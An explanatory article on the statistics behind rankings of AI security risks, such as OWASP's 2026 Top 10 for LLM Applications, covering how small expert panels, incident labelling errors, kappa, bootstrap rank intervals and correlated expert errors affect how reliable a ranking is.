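# How small expert panels and inconsistent incident labelling affect rankings of AI security risks

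## How do expert surveys and incident counts become a ranking of AI security risks?

A ranking of AI security risks lists the ways software that uses artificial intelligence can fail or be attacked, with the most serious first. Organisations publish these rankings because security teams do not have enough time and money to defend against everything at once.

One such list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that issues free guidance on software security. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and an LLM application is any product built around one, from a customer-service assistant to a coding tool. The first edition came out in 2023, the second was dated 2025, and the third appeared in August 2026. Readers downloaded the third edition more than 10,000 times in its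 first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026). The list is meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). In practice, a high position can determine whether a risk gets a protective control, a test or a line in an audit.

Nobody can measure the seriousness of these risks directly, because that would require knowing how often each kind of failure happens in every company, including the failures companies keep to themselves, and how much damage each one does. People who compile rankings therefore ask experts or count reported incidents instead. Earlier OWASP editions were based on votes, and the 2026 edition is the first to use incident counts as well. The main public account of its method is Lambros and Wilson (2026), *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis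 of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which serves as the running example from here on.

### Asking experts

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for structured judgments about quantities or priorities that nobody can measure directly. The experts who answer a survey are its respondents, and together they form its panel. In the OWASP survey, respondents scored each candidate risk on importance, and the organisers turned the scores into a median rank for each risk. The combined result of all these ratings is called the vote. If five respondents place a risk 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 5th and 9th, its median rank is 2, and it would still be 2 if the last respondent had placed the risk 20th. A median therefore limits the effect of one extreme answer, but it also hides how strongly a minority disagrees.

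In a Delphi study, panel members answer the same questions over several rounds. They see each other's anonymous answers after each round and may revise their own. The 2025 edition of the OWASP list also went through several votes, but each was on a new question. The timetable in OWASP (2024) has the community voting on existing entries in April, proposing new ones in May and June, and voting on the proposals in late June. A vote on the ranking was then scheduled in a newsletter from OWASP (2024), with responses due by September. For the 2026 edition, Lambros and Wilson describe one survey and mention no second round.

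The ranking also depends on who answers the survey. OWASP (2026) invited readers to take it through a link in its February newsletter. People who accept an open invitation are not a random sample of security practitioners. They are likely to follow the project closely, and many will know the previous list well.

### Counting incidents

Here, an incident is a publicly reported case of something going wrong with an AI system, usually described in a short text in a database, and the incident record is the collection of these reports. Using the reports to rank risks requires deciding which risk each one belongs to. Each entry in the list of risks is a category, and a classifier is any procedure that assigns incidents to categories. It can be a person with a codebook, a set of keyword rules or, increasingly, a language model. Incidents that fit no category are labelled "out of scope". For example,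 a biased hiring tool may do harm without involving any weakness in a large language model.

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of mistakes a classifier can make. Precision is the share of incidents given a label that deserve it. Recall is the share of incidents belonging to a category that the classifier finds. Suppose 100 incidents in a collection involve compromised suppliers. The classifier puts 80 incidents in that category, and 60 of them belong there. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Because it counts 80 incidents instead of 100, the category would wrongly rank below one that has 90 incidents and for which it also counts 90. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the classifier missed 40 incidents and wrongly added 40, it would count exactly 100.

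Estimating precision and recall requires a gold set, a batch of incidents that people have carefully labelled to serve as an answer key. Lambros and Wilson's gold set has 1,200 incidents. Their reviewer labelled each one from its text alone, then looked at the language models' labels before making a final decision.

Human labellers disagree too, so researchers often have two people (coders) label the same incidents and compare the results. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two coders who guessed would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

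κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two coders agree on 70 of 100 incidents and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which is 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Chance agreement depends on how often the coders use each label. With two labels, each used half the time by both coders, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If both coders instead use one label for 80% of incidents and the other for 20%, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 70 matches give a kappa of about 0.06. This matters for incident records because a few categories often hold most of the cases.

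### Stating the uncertainty

Survey results and counts both vary by chance, so a careful ranking includes intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. A 90% credible interval contains the true value with 90% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. Lambros and Wilson mostly use credible intervals.

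A rank interval is the range of positions that a risk could plausibly hold in a ranking. In Lambros and Wilson's ranking by incidents alone, the 90% interval for Sensitive Information Disclosure runs from about 1 to 6. For some other categories in the list of 20, it runs from 6 to 20, which excludes only the top five positions.

### The OWASP analysis of 2026

Lambros and Wilson worked with 20 candidate categories: the ten entries of the 2025 list, six new candidates that OWASP's working group was tracking, and four narrower risks that the group merged into broader ones. For instance, Data and Model Poisoning absorbed the subversion of a model through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Incidents filed under the narrower category count towards the broader one, which also keeps the better of the two ranks in the vote. These rules can raise but not lower a category that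 absorbs another, so the ranking depends partly on how the working group draws its categories.

The working group also decided which risks could appear on the list. The panel ranked Persistent Memory Poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in what an AI system remembers between sessions, fourth among the 20 candidates, but it is not in the published ten because the working group held back all six new candidates. One possible reason is that OWASP keeps a separate list for AI agents, which act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The project leads assign risks of that kind to the agent list, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. The vote and the incident counts settled only the order of ten categories that were already on the list.

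For the vote, Lambros and Wilson report about 29 respondents. For the incident record, they collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 received a usable label. The labelled incidents come from four public databases:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue of publicly disclosed software flaws that the MITRE Corporation maintains.
- GHSA, the security advisories of the code-hosting site GitHub.
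- OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a database of flaws in open-source software from the Open Source Security Foundation.
- AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a collection of harms and controversies that involve AI.

The three vulnerability databases supply 6,297 of the 6,639 labelled incidents, or 95%, and AIAAIC supplies the other 342. Vulnerability records consist of technical advisories and notes on repairs, while AIAAIC entries read like news summaries about deepfakes or discriminatory algorithms. A vulnerability record documents a flaw that somebody found and disclosed, and the flaw may never have harmed anyone. Most of the labelled incidents are therefore closer to defect reports than to successful attacks, but press coverage of the 2026 list uses the phrase "real incidents", which could easily lead readers to picture thousands of attacks.

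Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently assigned each incident to one of the 20 categories or labelled it "out of scope". By consensus, they labelled 2,394 incidents, more than a third of the labelled total, out of scope. One cause is that Lambros and Wilson gathered vulnerability records using AI-related keywords, which also match software with no language model in it. Their account is not fully consistent, since they say elsewhere that the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never uses the out-of-scope label.

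They then corrected the counts for estimated labelling errors, ranked the categories by the corrected rates, and combined that ranking with the vote. The combined ranking, called the blend, gives three-quarters of the weight to the vote and one quarter to the incidents.

OWASP published the following ranking in August 2026. The 2025 positions come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| 2026 | Category | What it covers | 2025 |
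|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data leaving through an unauthorised channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | Damaging actions by a system with too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Untrustworthy models, data or software from outside suppliers | 3 |
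| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training data or with the model itself | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that disrupts a service, runs up costs or lets outsiders copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False or misleading output credible enough to influence a decision or an action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of instructions and other material that the application hides from users | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) |
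| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Attacks on the numerical indexes from which an application retrieves text | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Passing the model's output to other software without adequate checks | 5 |

Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson's analysis is separate from this list and has lower standing. Both belong to the working group. Lambros co-leads the list, and Wilson founded and leads it. They ran the analysis before publication, against the group's ranking at the time. They call it exploratory, say it does not represent OWASP's views, and defer to the official document wherever the two overlap. It has not been peer reviewed. The ranking's author was also its statistical reviewer, and one person labelled the entire gold set.

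The study is more credible because its authors fixed their model specification and data snapshot before they read any results, and released the labels and the gold set in a public repository. Outsiders can recompute most of the figures. Checking the underlying incidents is harder, because the records carry internal numbers instead of the source databases' identifiers, and 497 of the labelled records come without their text. The authors also had a stake in the result, since they were testing a list that they lead. Their unfavourable findings, such as weak agreement between the vote and the incidents, are therefore somewhat easier to trust than their conclusion that the ranking is robust.

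### Twenty-nine respondents or hundreds?

Public accounts of the list differ widely on how many people contributed to it. Lambros and Wilson give a figure of about 29 for the survey. On the document's download page, OWASP (2026) credits the list's development to "hundreds of AI security experts", and the September press release uses similar words. Help Net Security reported that hundreds of practitioners had voted on the earlier editions, and Invicti, a security company, described the 2026 vote as the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, another security company, the project leaders wrote in the official document that hundreds of practitioners had weighed in on this and every previous edition.

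Both numbers could be correct, because hundreds of people may have helped draft, comment on or review the document while only 29 filled in the survey that produced the 2026 ranks. This is the most natural reading, but none of these accounts confirms it, gives another total for the 2026 survey or explains what "weighing in" involved. Lambros and Wilson's description of their repository lists the labelled incidents, the gold set and the models' output, but no individual survey answers. The word "about" is also unexplained, though it may mean that some respondents skipped some of the candidates.

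The discrepancy therefore remains unsettled. For calculating the vote's reliability, 29 is the figure to use, because it is the only number given for the survey itself and it comes from two people who lead the list. If hundreds of people did score the candidates, calculations based on 29 will understate the vote's precision.

### Three sources of error

A ranking built in this way can go wrong for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

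One source of error is that the panel has too few respondents. A different 29 people from the same community would have given somewhat different scores, and risks with similar scores could have swapped ranks. This error is random, so it shrinks as the panel grows, and a rank interval can express it. But if the open invitation attracts people who think alike, a larger panel will not reduce the bias they share.

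Wrong labels are a separate problem. When a classifier mislabels an incident, one category gains a case and another may lose one. Collecting more incidents does not fix this, because the classifier will keep confusing the same categories. Errors are also more common in some categories than in others. Lambros and Wilson estimate that precision ranges from 93% for the best categories to 13% for the worst. Better definitions, better classifiers and statistical correction can all reduce the resulting distortion in the counts.

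The remaining error, measuring something other than risk, is the hardest to see in the numbers. A vote measures what practitioners worry about, and Lambros and Wilson themselves warn that recent reading and last year's list influence those worries. An incident count covers only what people discovered, disclosed and entered in a database. It gives a minor bug the same weight as a large breach and includes few cases of threats that are only a few months old.

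Infosecurity Magazine reported that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending against it so actively that few clean attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the danger. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires data on how many attacks companies face and how many their defences stop, which neither opinion surveys nor databases of disclosed flaws contain.

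## How much can a ranking from a small panel change by chance?

A different panel of 29 would probably have put some of the OWASP risks in a different order. Statisticians call this variation sampling error and can estimate its size before a survey.

The individual OWASP answers are not public, so the calculations here use an invented survey of the same size. Each of 29 respondents rates every risk from 1 to 5, and the ratings of each risk have a standard deviation of 1.

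### The error in one average

The standard deviation describes how far individual ratings typically lie from their average. If 40% of a community would give a risk a 5, 30% a 4, 20% a 3 and 10% a 2, the average is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1. Real surveys show both more and less disagreement than this. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI research on five-point scales. Standard deviations were as low as 0.45 in the areas with the strongest reported agreement and reached about 1.7 in those with the strongest reported disagreement.

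The standard error describes how much the average itself would vary from one panel to the next:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of respondents) = 1 / √29 ≈ 0.19

Multiplying the standard error by 2.05 gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 0.38. The multiplier is slightly larger than the usual 1.96 because 29 answers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the panel's average for a risk is 4.0, the whole community's average could plausibly be from 3.6 to 4.4.

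The square root in the formula makes precision expensive. Halving the error takes four times as many people, or 116 instead of 29.

### Telling two risks apart

The order of two risks depends on the gap between their averages, and both averages contain errors. These errors partly cancel when the same people rate both risks. A strict respondent marks both of them down, which leaves the gap unchanged. The correlation between the two sets of ratings measures how strong this effect is. With a correlation of 0.3, the difference between one person's two ratings has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of:

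1² + 1² − (2 × 0.3 × 1 × 1) = 1.4

The gap's standard deviation is √1.4, or about 1.18, and the standard error of the average gap is 1.18 / √29, or about 0.22. Multiplying this by 2.05, as before, gives 0.45. If the panel's averages for two risks differ by less than 0.45, the survey has not shown at the usual 5% level that the community rates them differently.

A true gap of 0.45 would still often go undetected, because about half of all panels would happen to show a smaller one. Survey planners therefore usually aim for 80% power, which means that four panels in five would detect the gap. The standard approximation adds 0.84 to the 1.96 of the significance test:

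detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.22 ≈ 0.6

Rearranging the formula gives the number of respondents that a particular gap requires:

respondents = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.4 / gap² ≈ 11 / gap²

A gap of 0.2 therefore needs about 275 people. The table also gives the chance that a panel of 29 would put the two risks in the wrong order.

| True gap between two risks | Respondents needed for 80% power | Chance that 29 respondents reverse the order |
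|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 31 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 69 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 122 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 275 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 32% |

When the true gap is 0.2, a panel of 29 gets the order right about 82% of the time but finds a statistically significant gap only about 15% of the time (last two columns). The order from a small survey can therefore be the best available guess and still be very uncertain.

These numbers depend on the assumed correlation and standard deviation of the ratings. For a gap of 0.2, the required panel grows from 275 to about 390 if the two sets of ratings are uncorrelated, and shrinks to about 160 if the correlation is 0.6. Disagreement among respondents matters more, since a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1 raises the required panel to more than 600 for the same gap.

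### Why ranks are less stable than scores

A risk's score depends only on its own ratings, but its rank also depends on the ratings of every other risk. Twenty risks form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and the two risks in any pair can swap places.

Suppose the community's true averages for 20 risks are evenly spaced from 3.0 to 4.5. Neighbours are then only 0.08 apart, and a panel of 29 would put any two neighbours in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Across the whole list, a typical panel would reverse about 16 of the 190 pairs. An error of only 0.19 in one score, which is one standard error, is enough to move a risk past two of its neighbours, for example from eighth to tenth.

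Risks that stand apart from the rest are much less likely to change rank by chance. In the rank intervals that Lambros and Wilson give for the OWASP vote, Prompt Injection ranges from 1 to 2 and Persistent Memory Poisoning from 2 to 7. Misinformation could hold any position from 9 to 16, and Weaponized LLM Abuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm, any position from 13 to 20. We can therefore be confident about first place, but much less so about the order of the lower half.

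Testing many pairs also makes false discoveries likely. If all 20 risks had the same true score, an analyst who tested all 190 pairs at the 5% level would expect nine or ten "significant" gaps by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 29 respondents, this raises the gap needed for significance from 0.45 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale, and few neighbouring risks will be that far apart.

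### What medians do to ties

Many expert surveys report medians instead of averages. On a five-point scale, the median of 29 ratings is always a whole number, because it is the 15th rating when they are sorted. Twenty risks must therefore share at most five values. In practice they will share fewer, since few serious risks are likely to have a median of 1 or 2. This leaves a few large groups of tied risks, and the organisers' tie-breaking rule determines the order within each group.

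A single answer can also move a median by a full point. If 14 respondents give a risk a 5 and the other 15 give it a 4, the median is 4. If one person then changes a 4 to a 5, the median rises to 5, while the average rises by 0.03. One answer can therefore move a risk near such a boundary from one tied group to another.

OWASP's organisers used a median rank for each risk. One way to calculate it is to turn each respondent's ratings into positions and then take the median position. This gives finer results than a median rating, but ties remain within each respondent's ratings, because anyone who rates 20 risks from 1 to 5 must give at least four of them the same score. If a respondent gives six risks a 5, the analyst could count all six as 1st, all as 6th, or all as 3.5, the middle of the positions they occupy. *csranks*, a guide to ranking software (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024),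 treats this as a setting for the analyst to choose.

The rule for ranking tied ratings affects how much weight generous respondents have. If 5 is the top rating, someone who gives ten risks a 5 places each at 5.5 under the middle-position rule, which is the middle of positions 1 to 10, while someone who gives only one 5 places that risk 1st. Lambros and Wilson do not report which rule the organisers used or how many points the rating scale had.

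### Putting an interval around a rank

The most common way to find a rank interval is the bootstrap, which imitates repeated surveys by reusing the answers from the one survey that took place. For a panel of 29, it works as follows:

1. Draw 29 answer sheets at random from the 29 real ones, returning each sheet before drawing the next. Some respondents will appear several times, and about 36% will not appear at all.
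2. Recalculate every risk's score and rank from the drawn sheets.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and record the ranks.
4. For each risk, discard the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of its ranks. The remaining range is a 90% rank interval.

It is important to draw whole answer sheets, because that preserves the correlation between one person's ratings of different risks.

For example, suppose 12 respondents rate risk A one point above risk B, 9 rate B one point above A, and 8 rate them equally, so A ranks higher in the survey. In the resampled surveys, A would rank higher about 71% of the time, rank lower about 22% of the time, and tie with B in the rest. The published list would show A above B, but not how often the order could change.

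Panels that set research priorities already use bootstrapping. *Ideometrics* (2025) describes how organisers can put bootstrap intervals around each research idea's score in the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) scheme. The scheme has led to more than 200 published exercises.

The bootstrap can make a risk's rank interval too narrow when true scores are close together. If all 20 risks had the same true score, 29 respondents would still produce different averages, and the resampled surveys would carry over those chance differences. A risk that came first by luck would keep ranking near the top, even though another panel could just as easily have put it last.

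Statisticians have studied this problem mainly for league tables. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued in *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996) that comparisons between schools or hospitals must account for statistical uncertainty, including uncertainty in their ranks. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm later developed a general method in *Inference for Ranks* (2024) that derives ranks from the gaps between scores.

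Chetverikov and colleagues explain how to find the interval for one risk. The analyst estimates its gap to every other risk and the standard error of each gap, then puts an interval around each gap, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true gaps at once with 95% confidence. To find the right width, a computer repeatedly simulates random errors with the same variances and correlations as the estimates. It records the largest error relative to its standard error in each simulation, and takes the value that 95% of these largest errors fall below.

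Then the analyst counts. Suppose that three of 20 risks score clearly higher than the risk in question, and eight score clearly lower. Its rank can be no better than 4th and no worse than 12th. The general formula for the interval is:

from (number clearly higher + 1) to (total number of risks − number clearly lower)

How wide the gap intervals need to be depends on what the reader wants to know. Placing a single risk requires only the comparisons that involve it. Getting every position in the list right at once requires all 190 comparisons and therefore wider intervals. A reader who cares only about the top five can list every risk that might belong there, which will usually be more than five.

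Chetverikov and colleagues applied the method to 2018 mathematics scores from 37 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have belonged in the top five. Poland, in fifth place, scored 515.6 and Switzerland, in sixth, scored 515.3, a difference of 0.3 points with a standard error of about 3.9. The interval for Colombia, in last place, contained only 37th. Uncertainty was greatest in the middle of the table, where many countries had similar scores.

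PISA tests thousands of pupils, and the method's guarantee is only approximate for smaller samples. With 29 respondents and a five-point scale, the true coverage could differ from the stated 95%. An exact version exists for surveys in which each respondent picks one option, as in an opinion poll. To compare two options, the analyst counts only the people who chose one of them and calculates how often a fair coin would give such an uneven split. If 12 respondents name risk A as the most serious and 6 name risk B, the probability of A leading by at least that much is about 12%. A two-to-one lead would therefore not be enough to establish which risk ranks higher, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) covers exact methods for a much broader class of models.

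### A ranking with three ratings behind first place

The size of a panel can overstate how many ratings each item received if members do not rate everything. For example, in a survey that ranks research priorities rather than risks, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to assess 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 responded. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip unfamiliar areas, so the survey produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

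O'Brien and colleagues asked for two ratings of each area, both from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how strongly respondents agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

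The winner was research on forecasting which new abilities appear as AI models grow. It received three importance ratings, all of them 5, and four tractability ratings with an average of 4.25:

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25

If one more person had given it an importance rating of 3, the average importance would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) / 4 = 4.5, and the score would have been:

4.50 × 4.25 = 19.1

That score is below those of the next three areas (20.2, 20.2 and 19.7) and level with that of the area in fifth place. Only another 5 would have kept the area in first place, because even a 4 would have lowered its score to 20.19, just below the runner-up's 20.22.

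The usual formula for standard error also fails when all three ratings are identical. Their standard deviation is zero, so the calculated standard error is zero, which would imply perfect certainty. But if the standard deviation among all qualified experts is 1, the 95% interval for an average of three ratings is about plus or minus 1.1 points, on a scale only four points wide.

The promise score is the product of two averages, so errors in either one affect it. Even if experts mostly agreed, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on each question, the standard error of the first-place area's score would be about 2.5. The gap between first and fifteenth place was only 4.25. The sixth-place area, detecting abilities that earlier tests missed, was measured far more precisely than the first-place area. It had 16 ratings on each question, and the 95% interval for its average importance is about plus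 or minus 0.3.

Areas with few ratings also tend to gather at both ends of such a ranking, because averages of fewer numbers vary more. The top two areas each had only three importance ratings, and the bottom three each had three ratings on each question. Chance would produce this pattern, although this does not prove that their positions are accidental. O'Brien and colleagues dropped another 29 areas for having two or fewer ratings on at least one question. This removed every area in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, so these subjects are missing from the ranking because of who responded, not because respondents had a low opinion of them.

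They acknowledge that the sample is small and uneven, and ask readers to treat the results as directional. Their broader findings are better supported than the exact positions. For instance, six of the top ten areas involve evaluating dangerous capabilities, a pattern that draws on many more ratings than any one area has. If the 29 OWASP respondents rated most of the 20 candidates, each position in their vote is based on several times as many ratings as a typical position in this survey of 53.

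### What happens when researchers resample real panels

The formulas assume a particular amount of disagreement. Researchers with data from a large panel can check the effect of panel size directly by drawing smaller panels from it and seeing how often the results change.

In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) drew random samples from the first rounds of three health-research surveys, which had 175, 333 and 553 usable respondents. They drew 1,000 samples for each panel size, calculated the median rating of every item in each sample, and counted how many medians exactly matched those of the full survey. On average, 67% matched with 20 people, 73% with 30, 81% with 60 and 90% with 200.

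A panel of about 30 would therefore get a different median for roughly one item in four, or about five risks in a list of 20. The figure may not transfer exactly, because these surveys used nine- and ten-point scales, on which an exact match is harder than on a five-point scale. Many of the mismatches may also have been small. But Manyara and colleagues tested ratings, not ranks, and a small change in a rating can move an item several places.

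In the same study, panel size seemed to have little effect on how many items reached consensus. On average, 69% did so with 20 people and 68% with 500. But different items may pass the threshold each time, even if the total stays the same.

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested how rankings vary with the number of experts, using data from 91 experts who had judged 205 ideas for research on newborn health. With samples of 15 experts, a typical top 20 shared 12 ideas with the full panel's top 20, compared with about two expected by chance. The overlap rose to 15 with samples of 55. Even with samples of 90, it was only 16, so the full panel's top 20 was itself uncertain.

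The ranking of all 205 ideas looked much steadier. With 45 experts, its correlation with the full panel's ranking reached 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A quarter of the top 20 can change even when the correlation over the whole list is this high. The overlap matters more to readers of a top ten, because most of the correlation comes from separating ideas that are far apart in the ranking.

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that opinion stabilises at around 45 to 55 experts, but they define stability as an overlap of 15 out of 20 ideas, a threshold they call arbitrary. Sampling error keeps falling as a panel grows. Going from 55 experts to 90 reduces the standard error by about 22%, although the benefit may be too small to see in a count of 20 ideas.

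Some advice on Delphi studies recommends much smaller panels. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (2023) suggests 8 to 23 people. It cites *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005) for the upper figure, but cautions that this is a single, dated study. Akins and colleagues surveyed 23 experts in healthcare quality, resampled their answers with the bootstrap to generate two much larger sets, and found that the averages barely changed.

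That result was almost guaranteed because every simulated answer came from one of the same 23 people. The averages had to stay close to the originals, however many answers were simulated. The test cannot show what a 24th expert would have said. Yoshida and colleagues make a similar criticism, and they avoided the problem by drawing samples no larger than their panel.

Only about 100 people in the United States met Akins and colleagues' entry criteria, so their panel covered nearly a quarter of the relevant population. Sampling error is smaller when a panel includes a large share of the population it represents, in this case by about 12%. The members also had similar training, which tends to reduce disagreement. An open survey of security practitioners is unlikely to have either advantage.

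Much of the remaining disagreement about panel size arises because panels have different purposes. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) notes that Delphi panels are not designed around statistical power. It suggests 10 to 30 members when they share a discipline, and 30 or more, sometimes up to 60 to 90, when they come from several groups. In many Delphi studies, the panel decides which items to include in a guideline, and a small panel can do that well when most members clearly favour or reject an item. Ranking 20 plausible risks is harder because the panel must distinguish between items that nearly everyone considers important.

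### Would another panel agree, and would it be right?

All of these methods test whether the same community would give the same answer again, not whether that answer is right. Yoshida and colleagues say that no gold standard exists for judging the accuracy of an opinion about priorities, so they studied only how repeatable such opinions were.

More respondents reduce sampling error but not a bias that the respondents share. Suppose a community rates a risk at 4.5 because of recent headlines, but would rate it at 3 with full information. A panel of 29 would report about 4.5, plus or minus 0.38. Surveying 2,900 people would narrow the margin to 0.04, but the estimate would still be about 1.5 points too high.

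Repeatability also depends on which community the panel represents. When Yoshida and colleagues split their experts by location, the top 20 ideas from high-income countries and the top 20 from low- and middle-income countries had only 8 in common. The top 20 lists of researchers and non-researchers had 10 in common. Some of this difference is due to chance because the groups were fairly small, but the authors think location had a considerable effect. A panel from one group could reliably repeat its own ranking and still disagree with a panel from the other.

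For an open survey such as OWASP's, the community is the people who tend to see the invitation and answer it. The interval of 1 to 2 for Prompt Injection therefore means another panel of similar volunteers would very probably rank it at or near the top. The interval doesn't measure how likely prompt injection is to be the most serious risk.

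## Does a larger panel give a more accurate ranking?

Adding respondents reduces sampling error but not the mistakes that respondents share. A larger panel therefore improves a ranking less when its members make similar errors.

### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

The effective number of experts is the number of fully independent experts whose average would be as precise as the panel's. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller group of independent ones. In the simplest case, all experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have the same correlation, r. The formula for a panel of n experts is then:

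effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between any two experts' errors (r) is 0.3, a panel of 29 is equivalent to 29 / (1 + 28 × 0.3) = 29 / 9.4, or about 3.1 independent experts. A panel of 272 is equivalent to about 3.3. The effective number of independent experts never exceeds 1/r, however many people join.

| Correlation between experts' errors (r) | 29 experts count as | 272 experts count as | Upper limit |
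|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 272 | none |
| 0.01 | 22.7 | 73.3 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 12.1 | 18.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between experts removes most of the benefit of a large panel. Clemen and Winkler warn that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when sources depend on each other. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a later paper on their result, examines how much information one more correlated expert adds.

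To see where the formula comes from, treat each rating as the true value plus two errors, one that the whole panel shares and one that belongs to the individual. If σ² is the variance of one expert's total error, r is the proportion of it that comes from the shared part. Averaging shrinks only the individual part:

variance of the average = σ² × r + σ² × (1 − r) / n

The average of k independent experts has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the effective number.

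This r describes how far different people are wrong in the same direction about the same risk. The calculations for a panel of 29 involved a different correlation, between one person's ratings of two risks. A common cause of shared error is overlapping information, the subject of *Combining Overlapping Information*. When ten analysts have all read the same incident report, their opinions reflect only one piece of evidence.

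It is hard to estimate r because measuring experts' errors requires knowing how serious a security risk truly is, and nobody knows that. The spread of the answers reflects only the errors that differ between experts, not the error they share. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 around the panel's average, as in the invented survey of 29. The average is typically off by 0.19 if there is no shared error and by 0.68 if r is 0.3, yet the answers would look the same in both cases. With r at 0.3, a panel of 272 would still be off by 0.66. Researchers can estimate r from questions with known answers, but experts may share different errors on those questions than on the risks themselves. The value of 0.3 used here is therefore an illustration and was not measured on any security panel.

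If every expert on a panel scores every risk one point too high, the ranking doesn't change. A shared error can change the ranking only when it favours some risks over others, for example because one type of attack gets more conference talks. For rankings, r should therefore describe errors in the differences between risks' scores, which could be more or less correlated than errors in the scores themselves.

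### A panel of 272

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. Their panel was nine times the size of OWASP's, and their list of risks was much broader, including unemployment, environmental harm and the concentration of power.

The study used a three-round Delphi process. Experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of the panel's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

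Each expert rated a risk's severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 3, "substantial", included 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. Level 5 included more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Splitting the points equally between levels 3 and 4 would produce a score of 3.5. The main results assume that organisations and governments take no additional measures against the risks.

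Experts rated the severity of risks only within their own areas of expertise, so no risk was rated by all 272. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and averaged about 96. If r were 0.3, this range would make almost no difference, since 34 experts would count as 3.1 independent ones and 163 as 3.3.

The five risks with the highest severity were:

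| Risk | Experts in this area | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

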